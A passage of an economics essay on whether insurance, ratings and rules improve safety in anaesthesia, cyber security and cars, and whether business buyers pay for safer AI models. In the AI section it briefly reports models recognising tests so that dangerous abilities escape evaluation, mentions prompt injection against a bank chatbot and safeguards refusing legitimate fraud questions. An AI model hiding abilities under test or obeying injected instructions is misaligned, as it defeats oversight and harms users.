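Claims in Massachusetts fell. The state's insurer had received six to eight claims a year for injuries from lack of oxygen. It received six in the second half of 1987, none against anaesthetists in the new scheme, then none for 15 months and two in the 11 months after that. But patients often take a year or more to file a malpractice claim, so some of the claims that would normally have arrived in 1988 would have been about operations before the scheme, which it could not have made safer. The anaesthetists who volunteered may also have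 been more careful than the others to begin with.

The Harvard record has a similar weakness. Only one of the 11 accidents happened in the three years after the standards came in, but there had been only about one a year before, so the drop could have been luck. Islam and Auerbach note that the difference was not statistically significant.

A randomised trial of 20,802 surgical patients found no difference in deaths or complications after surgery between patients with and without pulse oximetry, though staff noticed more episodes of low oxygen with the monitor. The trial is strong evidence against a large effect on overall deaths, but much weaker evidence about the accidents that worried insurers. At Harvard's rate of 11 per million operations, a trial of that size would include about 0.2 of these accidents on average, with or without monitors.

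Malpractice claims give another reason for doubt. The anaesthetist Frederick Cheney and colleagues later studied closed claims from across the United States and found that the share involving death or permanent brain damage had fallen, but that the fall did not track the use of the monitors. This suggests that much of the improvement had other causes, though it can't rule out a benefit either, because the study measured a share of claims rather than the rate of injury per operation.

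*ASA Panel Examines Improved Anesthesia Mortality/Morbidity* (Eichhorn, 1990) reports a debate in which nine speakers close to the events gave different explanations for the improvement in anesthesia safety, including better monitors, training and drugs. Mark Wood, of the insurer St. Paul, said his industry had pushed hard for oximeters and capnographs through discounts and restrictive terms. He also said that claims of all types had become rarer and less severe, including those unrelated to oxygen, which made it difficult to isolate any one cause. Cheney thought the publicity around the standards had done more than the standards themselves. One speaker was not sure there had been any improvement, because nobody had reliable data on outcomes.

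Colorado's experience also suggests discounts may not have been essential. Its insurer offered none and did not require anaesthetists to follow its guidelines, yet it reported fewer claims and cut premiums. The insurer may have helped by spreading information about what was going wrong.

Insurers probably did speed up the use of monitors, since doctors had to use them to get the discount. It is less certain that this made patients much safer. The ASA had only speculative evidence of a benefit when it adopted its standards, and insurers offered discounts before the trial had results. An insurer can pay customers to take a precaution that turns out to do little, just as a crash rating can reward a carmaker for a small design change that doesn't make the car safer.

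### Cyber insurance

The American government once hoped that insurers would do for computer security what they seemed to have done for anaesthesia. In 2012 the Department of Homeland Security asked a group of experts how to help the cyber insurance market grow. The hope was that insurers would learn from claims which defences worked, and then give discounts to firms that used them. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI*, argue that this did not happen. (Schwarcz is also one of the two critics of regulation by insurance.)

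Insurers mostly judged a firm's security by a long questionnaire. A firm could truthfully answer that it used multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password, and still have old accounts without it. Because the answers revealed so little, most insurers based their prices on the firm's revenue and industry. *Post-Incident Audits on Cyber Insurance Discounts* (2019) found that good security could earn a discount of up to 25%, but that individual underwriters set the amount case by case. A firm considering better security therefore couldn't easily tell how much it would save on insurance.

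An insurer can also wait until a customer makes a claim, check whether the customer's answers were true, and refuse to pay if they were not. Ben-Shahar and Logue defend this approach because it is much cheaper than inspecting everyone. But it only encourages honest answers, and a firm that admits to weak security may pay hardly any more for insurance than a careful one.

In 2019 and 2020 insurers were surprised by a surge in claims for ransomware, in which criminals lock a victim's files and demand payment. They doubled or tripled many customers' premiums. Many also required security measures such as encryption, firewalls and multi-factor authentication. According to Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions*, this pressure helped to make multi-factor authentication standard. This is plausible, since a firm that needed cover had to comply. But the threat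 of ransomware also gave firms a reason to adopt multi-factor authentication without pressure from insurers, and there is no good evidence that insured firms became safer than similar uninsured ones.

Cyber insurers' loss ratio, the share of premiums that they pay out in claims, rose sharply in 2020 and 2021 and then returned to its earlier level. Trout takes this as a sign that insurers can price cyber risk as a whole, but accepts that the figures are weak evidence of whether they can tell a careful firm from a careless one. The fall in the ratio also doesn't show that customers became safer, because an insurer that doubles its prices halves its loss ratio if its claims stay the same.

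Insurers can also reduce claims without reducing harm. In *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (2025), Schwarcz and Wolff report that insurers supply lawyers to oversee the investigation of a cyberattack. These lawyers sometimes prefer not to record which safeguards were in place, in case the victims sue and obtain the records. As a result, even insurers often don't know which security measures work best. In anaesthesia, by contrast, claims files helped doctors find out what was killing patients.

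Cyber insurance has since become cheaper again, with prices falling for eight quarters in a row up to the first quarter of 2026, although claims are rising. In 2025, claims in America rose by 20% to 56,323, and the loss ratio rose from 48.7% to 53%, according to regulators' figures in *Cyber Insurance Losses Rise As Prices Keep Falling, NAIC Report Shows* (Hinton, 2026). The number of policies rose by 33% that year, so there were about 10% fewer claims per policy. Customers may have become more secure, but the fall could also be because the new customers were smaller firms or bought narrower cover.

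Underwriters have started to ask for documented evidence that a firm has improved its security, instead of relying on questionnaires, according to *Cyber rates are falling but insurers are asking harder questions* (Rosanes, 2026). They are doing this while competing on price, which in theory should make them less demanding, because a customer who dislikes their questions can go elsewhere. Asking for evidence would fix one of the main weaknesses that Schwarcz and Wolff describe. It is too early to know whether it has reduced attacks, and falling prices make any discount for good security worth less. Prices may not fall much further, since *Cyber rates keep falling* (Snape, 2026) reports that price cuts have become harder to get.

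### Which risks suit insurers

The differences between these cases suggest that insurers are more likely to make their customers safer when they see enough claims to learn from and the causes stay the same. Anaesthetic accidents were rare, but an insurer with thousands of doctors and 13 years of records could find a pattern, and patients' need for oxygen doesn't change. Hackers change their methods when targets improve their defences, so last year's claims are a poorer guide to next year's.

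The insurer also has to be able to check cheaply whether the customer has taken the precaution. It can find out much more easily whether a petrol station has replaced an old tank than whether a large company has configured its network properly.

Insurers cope best when their customers' losses are independent. A leaking tank in one town does not cause a leak in the next, but a flaw in Windows or Amazon's cloud service could affect thousands of customers at once. Many cyber insurers therefore limit how much cover they sell and exclude state-sponsored attacks and attacks on critical infrastructure. These exclusions protect the insurer but also remove its reason to help customers prevent those attacks.

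Trout would put less weight on frequent claims, because he argues that insurers work hardest on large risks, where they can't wait for data. American Nuclear Insurers, for example, employs nuclear engineers, inspects power plants and bases its premiums partly on the results. Trout also cites research in which insurance sometimes increased small, frequent pollution but reduced catastrophic pollution. However, some of that research is about fuel tanks, which leak thousands of times a year in the United States at a typical cost of $125,000. These leaks look more like frequent, moderate losses than catastrophes. The nuclear example is more convincing, but nuclear plants are also among the most tightly regulated businesses in the country, so it is hard to say how much the insurer adds to their safety.

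Ownership also matters. Most of the best-known successes involve mutuals, insurers owned by their customers. Because those customers keep the savings from fewer accidents, a mutual loses less when a rival copies its safety research. Harvard's insurer had a similar structure, and doctors owned the insurer that offered the 25% discount in Kansas.

Insurers can't help reduce a risk they refuse to cover. When nuclear power was new, they would not cover power plants, and after 11 September 2001 affordable terrorism insurance disappeared. In both cases the government had to intervene before insurers would offer cover, and they put little effort into modelling the risk until then.

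## What do rules achieve that buyers do not?

Courts and insurers put a price on harm and let the firm decide how to respond. A safety standard leaves the firm less choice, because it can't sell a product that fails the standard. But a standard adds only the safety that buyers would not have brought about anyway, and that amount is hard to estimate. Two car technologies allow a rough estimate, because carmakers had fitted each to many vehicles before any law required it.

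### Stability control

Electronic stability control brakes individual wheels when a car begins to skid, which helps the driver keep it on the road. Kahane (2014), in *Updated Estimates of Fatality Reduction by Electronic Stability Control*, compared fatal crashes in the last years before a model got the system with those in the first years after. Among cars, fatal rollovers fell from 353 to 98. To allow for differences in the number of cars on the road, Kahane also counted crashes that stability control could hardly prevent, such as those in which another vehicle hit a stationary car. These fell from 1,437 to 986, so rollovers fell by 60% relative to them. Fatal single-vehicle crashes overall, excluding those that killed pedestrians or cyclists, fell by 38% for cars and 56% for pickups, SUVs and vans.

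Buyers had a selfish reason to want electronic stability control, which helps drivers avoid skidding. But eight years after BMW introduced it, only 29% of new American vehicles had it, mostly luxury cars and expensive SUVs. In April 2007, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, issued a rule requiring it. The rule took effect in stages from model year 2009 and covered every new light vehicle from 2012.

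How much the stability control rule achieved depends on how many vehicles would have had the technology without it. NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Electronic Stability Control Systems; Controls and Displays* (2007) estimated that stability control would save 5,300 to 9,600 lives a year once every light vehicle had it. If the share of new vehicles with it had otherwise stayed at 29%, the rule would account for the other 71%, or about 3,800 to 6,800 lives a year. That overstates the rule's effect, because the share was rising. NHTSA later observed that about 70% of vehicles had stability control while the government only listed it in its ratings programme. If the share had stayed at 70% without the rule, the rule would account for only 1,600 to 2,900 lives a year. But some makers were probably fitting it by then because they knew the rule was coming, so the true figure may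 lie between the two estimates.

Business buyers were no keener than private buyers to pay for safety equipment. The trade magazine Heavy Duty Trucking reported an official estimate that, before any rule required stability control, 26% of truck tractors built for model year 2012 would have it, at an average cost of $1,160. A haulage company can calculate the cost of a rollover much better than a family can, so ignorance probably does not fully explain the slow adoption.

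### Emergency braking

Automatic emergency braking detects a coming collision and applies the brakes if the driver doesn't. Regulators first relied on a promise from carmakers. IIHS (2016) announced that 20 carmakers, with more than 99% of the American market, would make the system standard on virtually all their light vehicles by September 2022, and on heavier pickups and vans three years later. NHTSA thought this would be three years faster than writing a rule.

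The makers kept the promise. About 90% of new light vehicles had emergency braking in 2022, and the last maker met the target for heavier vehicles in the production year that ended in August 2026, according to IIHS's *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026).

The deadline in the automakers' pledge, and the prospect of a rule if the pledge failed, seem to have influenced when they fitted automatic emergency brakes more than demand from buyers did. In 2020, five of the 20 makers still fitted the brakes to fewer than half their vehicles, according to IIHS's *10 automakers fulfill automatic emergency braking pledge ahead of schedule* (2020). IIHS's *Automakers fulfill autobrake pledge for light-duty vehicles* (2023) reports that Stellantis went from 43% in 2021 to 96% in 2022, and that General Motors went from 73% to 98% in the final year. If these companies had been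 losing many customers over the missing brakes, they would probably have moved sooner. IIHS's awards, which also rewarded crash prevention, may have encouraged the ten makers who finished early.

The promise was also fairly easy to keep. The table compares it with the rule that NHTSA issued in 2024.

| | 2016 commitment | 2024 federal rule |
|---|---|---|
| Crash with another vehicle | Slow by 10 mph in a test at 12 or 25 mph, or by 5 mph in both | Avoid the crash at up to 62 mph |
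| Pedestrians | Nothing | Avoid hitting them, in daylight and darkness |
| Vehicles covered | 95% of each maker's output | All |
| Deadline | 2022–23, or 2025–26 with heavier vehicles | 2029 (NHTSA has proposed 2031) |

Because the voluntary target applied to a maker's whole output, General Motors could meet it in 2023 with automatic emergency brakes on just 6% of its heaviest pickups and vans. Speed matters more than this gap in coverage, because the vast majority of deaths and injuries happen above 25 mph, according to NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles*. The voluntary system put the brakes in nearly every car, and the rule would make them work at those higher speeds. NHTSA estimates that the rule will save at least 362 lives and prevent or reduce 24,321 injuries a year.

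NHTSA also doubted that ratings would do as much for pedestrians, whose deaths are an external harm, but the evidence is more encouraging. IIHS began to rate pedestrian detection in 2019, and most new systems now have it. A maker that wants the IIHS award has to protect pedestrians even if its customers don't care about them. But someone has to decide to include pedestrians in the award, and buyers had not asked for that.

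### The same car in different countries

Carmakers sell similar models in countries with very different laws, which allows a cruder test of what rules add. In January 2014 Global NCAP, a British charity that crash-tests cars sold in poorer markets, released results for five popular small cars in India, tested in basic versions without air bags. All five scored zero stars for adult protection. One was the Volkswagen Polo, which scored four stars when it had two air bags. In Western Europe it would have been hard to buy a new Polo without air bags.

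Poorer buyers have less money to spend on safety, so weak rules do not explain the whole gap between countries. Carmakers' responses to the safety ratings are better evidence. Volkswagen stopped selling the Polo without air bags in India, although the law still allowed it. Suzuki's Alto, for years the country's best-selling car, got a standard driver's air bag only in 2019, when India made one compulsory. The rating was enough to change what a foreign brand with a reputation for solid cars sold, but it took a rule to make an air bag standard in the cheap car that sold the most.

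Ratings can also improve cars that already satisfy the law. Brazil required front air bags and antilock brakes in all new cars from 2014. The Chevrolet Onix had both but scored zero stars in 2017 because it protected occupants poorly in a side impact. General Motors strengthened it, and it scored three stars the next year. The Onix was Brazil's best-selling car before and after the test, so lost sales probably don't explain the change. Embarrassment and the expectation of stricter rules are more plausible reasons.

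Other cases mix the influence of rules with that of buyers. The Nissan Tsuru, a Mexican saloon without air bags, scored zero stars in 2013, and Mexicans kept buying it. In October 2016 Nissan announced that it would stop making the car, a day before testers crashed one into a Nissan Versa built for the United States. The Tsuru's driver would probably have died, and the Versa's would have had minor injuries. But Mexico had adopted new safety rules that year, which the Tsuru could not have met without a major redesign. India's ratings and laws also overlapped. Tata's Nexon earned the country's first five-star result in December 2018, a year after new models had to pass a crash test, and Tata advertised it heavily.

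India has since relied partly on the market. It set up its own rating programme in 2023, and the transport minister dropped a plan to require six air bags, arguing that competition was already leading makers to fit them. Relying on competition might work for models whose buyers read ratings, but the Alto gives reason to doubt it will work for the cheapest cars.

### How many lives have American standards saved?

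American vehicle standards prevented more than 860,000 deaths between 1968 and 2019, including about 40,000 in 2019, according to NHTSA's *50 Years of Vehicle Safety Standards Saved Hundreds of Thousands of Lives*. An earlier official study put the total at 613,501 for 1960 to 2012. Seat belts prevented 329,715 of those deaths, more than half, according to The Regulatory Review's *Safety Standards Make an Impact* (2015). Yet at least six in seven of Ford's customers in 1956 had declined to buy seat belts.

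The announcement credits the standards with saving all 860,000 lives. One of the studies behind it, *Historical Analysis of Costs and Benefits of FMVSS for Passenger Cars* (Simons, Blincoe and Kahane, 2024), separates equipment that makers installed voluntarily from equipment they installed because of a rule, and attributes 63% of the benefits to rules. If the same share applied to lives saved, rules would have saved about 540,000.

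Even that may be too high. Suppose 30% of cars met a standard before NHTSA proposed it, 50% did a year later, and all of them did the year after that. Simons and colleagues assume that without the rule the share would have stayed at 30% forever, so they credit the rule with the other 70%. If the market would have reached 70% by itself, as it perhaps did with stability control, the rule accounts for only the last 30%. The method also errs in the other direction, because it credits makers with some early equipment as if it were fully effective, though it would have failed the later standard.

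The case for the standards holds despite these errors because the benefits are so large. Simons and colleagues value the benefits due to rules at $10.9 trillion in 2019 dollars, against costs of $586 billion. If the rules produced only a quarter of those benefits but all of the costs, they would still return more than four dollars for every dollar spent. Most of the estimated benefit comes from assigning a dollar value to lost life and health. If only economic losses such as medical bills and lost wages are counted, the benefits due to rules are $2.3 trillion, and a quarter of that would roughly equal the cost. The average car buyer in 2019 paid about $1,600 for equipment that the rules had added since the 1960s.

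Estimates of this kind depend heavily on how many people are assumed to have died had there been no such policies. Jensen, writing for FairWarning, described a study by the epidemiologist Leon Robertson that estimated 5.8 million lives were saved between 1968 and 2015. The study also counted the effects of policies on drivers, such as drink-driving enforcement, but that is unlikely to explain why its figure is nearly ten times the official one.

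### Do drivers cancel out the gains?

In 1975 the economist Sam Peltzman argued that engineers' estimates ignored how drivers react to safer cars. Fast driving becomes less dangerous, so people may drive faster. He concluded that the first federal standards had not reduced road deaths, because riskier driving offset the protection for people in cars and put pedestrians in more danger.

Winston, Maheshri and Mannering (2006), in *An Exploration of the Offset Hypothesis Using Disaggregate Data*, set out the argument in a form that can be tested. In simplified terms, the effect of an air bag on the chance of an injury is

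net effect = β₁ + β₂ × β₃,

where β₁ is the effect of the air bag at a given speed, β₃ is how much faster people drive because they have one, and β₂ is how much extra speed raises the chance of injury. β₁ should be negative and the other two positive. If the two parts cancel, the air bag gets people to their destinations sooner and leaves them no safer.

Most earlier studies had found some offsetting, but they used totals for whole cities, states or countries, which can mislead if careful people buy safer cars first. Winston and his colleagues instead followed 1,307 drivers in Washington State from 1992 to 1996, 271 of whom switched to a car with an air bag. Careful drivers were more likely to get air bags and antilock brakes. Neither device had a statistically significant effect on collisions or injuries, and the economists concluded that drivers had traded the extra safety for faster trips.

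The data are too thin to support that conclusion. The sample contained only 16 accidents with evident injuries or worse. The best estimate was that an air bag cut the chance of such an accident by 20%, but the standard error was 25 percentage points, so the true effect could be anything from a fall of about 70% to a rise of about 30%. The economists take the gap between their 20% estimate and an official prediction of up to 40% as a sign of considerable offsetting. Elsewhere in the paper, however, they give NHTSA's prediction as 20% for injuries and up to 40% for deaths. Their estimate matches the prediction for injuries, which leaves no offsetting to explain. The study also has no data on driving speeds.

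Stability control gives a better test, because Kahane had data on thousands of fatal crashes, and any riskier driving should show up in them. Drivers with stability control were at fault in 16% fewer fatal crashes with other vehicles. Pedestrian deaths, which Peltzman would expect to rise, did not change significantly. Some drivers surely do take more risks when they have better brakes. Winston and colleagues cite research in which taxi drivers with antilock brakes followed the car in front more closely. But cancelling the benefit of stability control would take much more risky driving than is consistent with Kahane's figures.

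Winston and colleagues also pointed out that the national death rate had stayed near 1.75 per 100 million miles since 1992 while air bags spread. Axios' *Car safety tech cuts crashes, insurance claims* (2026) reports that it was 1.10 by 2025. Roads, medicine and drivers also changed, so neither figure is conclusive, but the later one removes one piece of evidence for complete offsetting.

### Security rules for connected devices

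Nobody can count lives saved by better passwords, and the laws on connected devices are much newer. Britain's Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure Act has applied to consumer devices since 29 April 2024. It makes three main demands of manufacturers:

- a device can't have a default password that is shared with other devices or easy to guess;
- the maker must publish a way to report security flaws;
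- the maker must state how long it will provide security updates.

Fines can reach £10 million or 4% of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher. Only the ban on bad passwords directly changes the device. The third demand requires only disclosure, so the maker may choose a short period as long as it states it, and buyers still have to notice the date and care about it.

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act goes much further and covers software as well as devices. Products must go on sale with secure default settings and no known exploitable flaws. Makers must provide security updates for at least five years, unless people are likely to use the product for less time. Most makers can declare for themselves that they comply, but riskier products such as firewalls need third-party assessment. The law came into force in December 2024. From 11 September 2026, makers must give authorities an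 early warning within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw in a product. The other main requirements apply from 11 December 2027.

It is therefore too early to judge the European law by its results. Compliance with the British law is easy to check, because anyone can look for a default password, a contact address and an update date, but it's harder to find out whether the law reduces attacks. A network of hijacked cameras like Mirai's draws on devices worldwide, so British homes and companies will still face attacks from cameras sold elsewhere. The law would help more if makers found it cheaper to use one secure design everywhere than to keep a less secure one for countries without a rule.

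### Delay, capture and small firms

Rules take a long time to write. Congress ordered NHTSA to issue 22 rules between 2012 and 2015. By 2022 the agency had finished six, all late, according to Legis1's *NHTSA Facing Implementation Backlog On Mandated Safety Rules* (2026). Its staff shrank from 790 in 2024 to 554 in January 2026. The agency began testing emergency braking in 2010, so carmakers will have had 21 years if the deadline moves to 2031. Even after a rule takes effect, older cars stay on the road. In 2014, two years after stability control became mandatory, only about 39% of passenger vehicles in use had it as standard equipment, according to NHTSA.

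NHTSA proposed the later date on 24 November 2026. Its administrator argued in *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years* that the technology had not improved as much as expected. Preliminary tests of 2025 models showed that they still struggled at high speed and in poor light. *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars* (Perez, 2026) quotes a safety group that called the delay unnecessary and noted that the same department was speeding up approval of self-driving cars, which also rely on automatic braking. At 362 lives a year, two years of cars built to the weaker standard would mean about 720 more deaths over the lifetime of those cars. The number would be smaller if makers improved the brakes anyway to earn good ratings. Systems that brake for no reason can also cause crashes.

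A delay that suits the industry may be a sign of capture, where a regulator comes to serve the firms it regulates, or a sign that the rule was too ambitious. The two are hard to tell apart from outside. The 737 MAX is a clearer warning. The FAA had delegated much of the aircraft's certification to Boeing employees, partly because they knew it better than FAA inspectors did. Regulators depend more on firms for information as products become more complicated.

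Rules can also protect large firms from small ones, because much of the cost of compliance doesn't depend on sales. If testing a new braking system costs $10 million, a maker that sells a million cars pays $10 per car, and one that sells 5,000 pays $2,000. NHTSA gives small manufacturers an extra year to comply, which only postpones the problem. Small software companies that have to document their security for European regulators face the same disadvantage. An established firm may therefore support a strict rule partly because it will hurt smaller competitors, so its support is weak evidence that the rule is good.

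### How a rule creates a market

A carmaker that voluntarily adds a $200 safety feature risks losing customers to a rival that leaves it out. If the law requires the feature, every carmaker bears a similar cost and can pass much of it on to buyers. Buyers also no longer need to work out which cars have the feature, so the law removes much of the hidden-quality problem that Akerlof described.

Suppliers gain the most certain reward from safety rules, because they can invest in production knowing that every manufacturer will have to buy. Larger volumes then lower the price, as Heavy Duty Trucking expected for stability control on trucks. The needle law did the same for makers of safer syringes, and hospitals began to compare one safer design with another.

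A rule that requires a safety feature ends the advantage a carmaker had from offering it first. Stability control could help sell an expensive SUV in 2006, but by 2012 every new car had it. Once a feature is required, a carmaker can earn a premium only for safety beyond the legal minimum, and only if buyers can see the difference. In 2024 IIHS replaced its original braking test with one that uses higher speeds and adds motorcycles and lorry trailers, and manufacturers have started to design for it.

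## Do AI customers choose or pay for safer models?

AI models have no equivalent of the Top Safety Pick award, partly because a "safe" model can mean one that gives reliable answers, protects customers' data, resists misuse, or is unlikely to contribute to a large-scale disaster. A business that buys the model benefits directly from only some of these properties.

### Which kinds of safety protect the buyer?

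A bank that uses a model to answer customers' questions has to correct any wrong answers and may have to refund people. If the model leaks account details, the bank loses customers and may face penalties. The bank therefore has a selfish reason to pay for reliability and data protection, much as a driver has a selfish reason to pay for a cabin that protects them in a crash.

The bank benefits from only some kinds of resistance to misuse. It wants its chatbot to withstand prompt injection (instructions hidden in text that the model reads) because an attacker might use it to obtain money. It has much less reason to care whether a stranger with a separate account can use the same model to write malware. Strict safeguards may even make the chatbot less useful to the bank, if they cause it to refuse legitimate questions about fraud.

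The bank gains almost nothing from a lower risk of disaster. A safeguard that cuts the yearly chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe by one in 100,000 would save the world $10 million a year on average. If the bank would bear a millionth of the loss, its share of that saving is $10 a year. It gets the $10 whether or not it is the developer's customer, so it has no selfish reason to choose the developer that installed the safeguard.

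The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) divides the risks of AI into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, such as effects on jobs. These categories suit policymakers, but they don't separate the risks a buyer would pay to reduce from other risks. Malfunctions, for example, include both unreliable answers, which hurt the buyer, and a loss of human control over AI, which could hurt everyone.

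Buyers can also check some kinds of safety more easily than others. The bank can try a model on a thousand old customer questions, count the mistakes, and read in the contract how long the supplier keeps its data. But it can do very little to check the risk of a disaster, and developers struggle to check it too. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish tests from real use, so dangerous abilities may go unnoticed before release. According to *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026), Anthropic told investors that its ability to measure its models' alignment "may decline". Low risk of large-scale harm is therefore close to a pure credence good. Most of its benefit also goes to people who aren't buying.

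### What business buyers ask for

Anthropic's sales material appeals to the buyer's own interests. In Anthropic's *Your partner in safer, more responsible AI*, an undated brochure from the time of its Claude 3.5 Sonnet model, the company promises "fewer PR crises, less downtime, and lower chances of regulatory fines." It supports this with three customers:

- A manager at nCino, which makes software for banks, said that one of the first things the company asked suppliers about was their trust and security policy, and that Anthropic seemed ahead of its competitors. He was also very impressed by the model's performance.
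- GitLab, a platform for software developers, praised Claude for avoiding unsafe or deceptive behaviour and for writing accurate code.
- DoorDash, a delivery company, used Claude in its contact centre, where the model could limit invented answers, prompt injection and abusive language.

Anthropic chose these examples, so they can't show how common such customers are. They also don't show that any of the three would have accepted a less capable model to get a safer one. But they suggest which kinds of safety sell, because nearly everything the customers mention protects the customers themselves, and none of them mentions catastrophic risk.

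Other commercial sources make similar claims with little evidence. *Will Anthropic's Draft S-1 Ignite a New Phase*, from Futurum Group, which sells research and advice to the technology industry, names reliability, security and business value as the main issues in companies' adoption of AI. A page for investors by inter.capital says Anthropic appeals to regulated industries partly because of its safety research and legal structure. It also gives Claude 42% to 54% of the market for AI coding in large companies, against about 21% for OpenAI. Those shares match surveys by Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic. Even if the shares are accurate, buyers can test coding tools on their own code, so the shares are better evidence of demand for good code than of demand for safety.

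Purchasing rules show what some buyers insist on. In April 2025 the White House budget office told federal agencies to write contracts that stop suppliers from training public AI models on an agency's private data without its consent. This protects the agency but doesn't require suppliers to make their models less dangerous to anyone else.

Some companies also ask suppliers for a certificate under ISO 42001, a 2023 counterpart of ISO 27001 for AI. The certificate covers how the supplier manages risk, not how any particular model behaves. Anthropic and Amazon's cloud division both had it by January 2025, so it does little to help a buyer choose between leading suppliers.

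In August 2025, Anthropic charged $3 per million tokens (fragments of text) that a customer sent to Claude Sonnet 4 and $15 per million that the model wrote. OpenAI charged $1.25 and $10 for GPT-5. Many businesses paid Anthropic's higher prices, but the models also differed in coding ability, speed and the number of tokens they needed for a task, so the price difference does not measure what buyers would pay for safety.

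Emami-Naeini and colleagues ran a choice experiment on smart speakers. A similar experiment with purchasing managers could separate these influences, but good public evidence of this kind is hard to find for AI models. Surveys of AI buyers often come from firms that sell software, advice or investments.

### Do companies with better safety grades sell more?

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for tighter control of AI, publishes the closest equivalent to a crash rating for AI developers. For its *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence up to 3 June 2026. The table gives each company's overall result, with a score out of about 4, and its grades in two of the six areas.

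| Company | Overall | Current harms | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | B− | D+ |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C | D |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | D− | F |
| Z.ai | D− (0.88) | C− | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− (0.87) | C− | F |
| xAI | F (0.65) | F | F |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | D− | F |
| Mistral | F (0.33) | F | F |

The current-harms grade is probably the most useful to a business because it covers safety benchmarks and privacy, though it also covers matters such as military use. The industry is weakest on existential safety, which concerns plans for preventing a catastrophe.

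AI companies' revenue and downloads don't clearly follow the experts' grades. Anthropic has the best grade, and its revenue rose from $41 million in 2023 to $4.6 billion in 2025 and $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, according to 虎嗅网's *Anthropic递交338页S-1招股书 拟纳斯达克上市冲刺美国AI第一股* (2026), a Chinese summary of the company's share-sale filing. But OpenAI's 2025 revenue was about $13 billion by press estimates, nearly three times Anthropic's. DeepSeek's free app reached the top of Apple's American download chart in January 2025, when people were excited by its ability and low cost. Google and Meta earn most of their money from advertising, so their total revenue is a poor measure of demand for their models.

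Even a perfect match between grades and sales would not show that safety caused the sales. In simplified form, an economist would want to estimate

log(sales) = β × safety grade + γ × capability + δ × price + error,

where β is the reward for safety. The three companies with the best grades also make some of the most capable models, so nine companies provide almost no way to tell β from γ. Duong and Scott could separate the Top Safety Pick award from the car because IIHS kept changing its criteria. The Future of Life Institute deliberately keeps its indicators largely the same from one edition to the next, which helps readers follow a company's progress but rules out that method.

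Commercial success may also raise a company's grade. A rich company can hire more safety researchers, pay outside testers, publish longer reports and spare staff to answer a long questionnaire. The institute sent the companies such a questionnaire, and the five that returned it took the top five places. Careful companies may be more willing to answer, but some of the gap between those five and the other four could reflect how much they disclosed rather than how careful they are.

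Comparing one company over time avoids some of these problems. Anthropic's overall grade was C+ in both the winter 2025 and summer 2026 editions, while its revenue rose from $4.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026 to $11.6 billion in the second. An improved safety grade therefore can't explain the increase. A good reputation might still have helped Anthropic benefit more from the growing demand for AI than a less trusted company would have.

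Most of Anthropic's growth seems to have come from existing customers. 虎嗅网 gives its net revenue retention as about 900%, which means these customers were spending about nine times as much as before. Total revenue in the first half of 2026 was fourteen times what it was a year earlier. If the two figures cover the same period, existing customers supplied almost two-thirds of that revenue. Better coding agents would give them a reason to spend nine times as much, but it is hard to see why Anthropic's safety record would, since they had already chosen the company. Trust may still have mattered, because a company is unlikely to give more work to a model it thinks is unreliable.

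### A weaker promise and higher sales

Anthropic also weakened its most important safety promise in February 2026. Version 3 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how it handles dangerous capabilities, removed the commitment to hold back a model if the safeguards were not good enough. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Anthropic now plans to keep pace with its rivals even if a release might be unsafe, and promises more only if it is ahead of them.

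Anthropic argued that if careful developers paused while careless ones continued, the world could become less safe. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told Time that unilateral commitments no longer made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", as *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* reports. Although this argument doesn't depend on profits, it assumes that a developer that paused would fall behind, and so that its caution would not keep customers from leaving. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have also weakened or dropped pledges to pause, according to the Future of Life Institute.

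Anthropic's sales more than doubled in the quarter after it withdrew the promise, which suggests that not many buyers had been paying for it. This is weak evidence, because new products could have hidden a substantial loss of sales, and most customers had probably never read the policy. But it fits the example of the bank, which had no selfish reason to pay for protection against a catastrophe.

### Grok in July 2025

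We could learn more about buyers from a visible failure than from a change in a policy document. On 8 July 2025 Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, praised Hitler and posted antisemitic messages on the social network X. The company apologised and deleted posts. On 14 July, the US defence department announced contracts worth up to $200 million each for several AI developers, including xAI.

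xAI did not lose this contract over the failure, even though it made headlines around the world. But the department must have been negotiating before the failure, and officials may have thought that a chatbot on a social network had little to do with a version for government use. The $200 million was also a ceiling, so xAI could have received far less.

The response of Grok's other users is harder to measure. xAI released Grok 4 on 9 July, the day after the worst posts, and people trying it would have raised Grok's usage that week even if others had left in disgust. An event study was also impossible because xAI had no publicly traded shares. A fair test would compare people who used Grok before the posts with users of rival chatbots over several months, because reactions to a scandal can fade as quickly as passengers' fear of the DC-10 did. There is no good public evidence of that kind on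 Grok.

### The Pentagon dispute

Anthropic received one of the same defence contracts in July 2025 but lost the work after a dispute over safety. The defence department wanted to use Anthropic's models for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic refused to allow their use for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026 President Trump said he had ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and the department labelled the company a supply-chain risk, meaning a danger to national security.

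The dispute has lasted much longer than most reactions to a crash or a recall. Nolan reports that a federal district court largely sided with Anthropic in August and found that the government had retaliated against the company for its speech. In September a divided appeals court panel upheld the label. By late October Anthropic had asked the full court to rehear the case.

Here a customer punished a developer for a safety measure rather than simply ignoring it, which has no close parallel among cars or aircraft. The limits would have restricted the buyer to protect people under surveillance or in the path of weapons. When a safeguard restricts the buyer to protect someone else, the buyer has a reason to pay more for a product without it.

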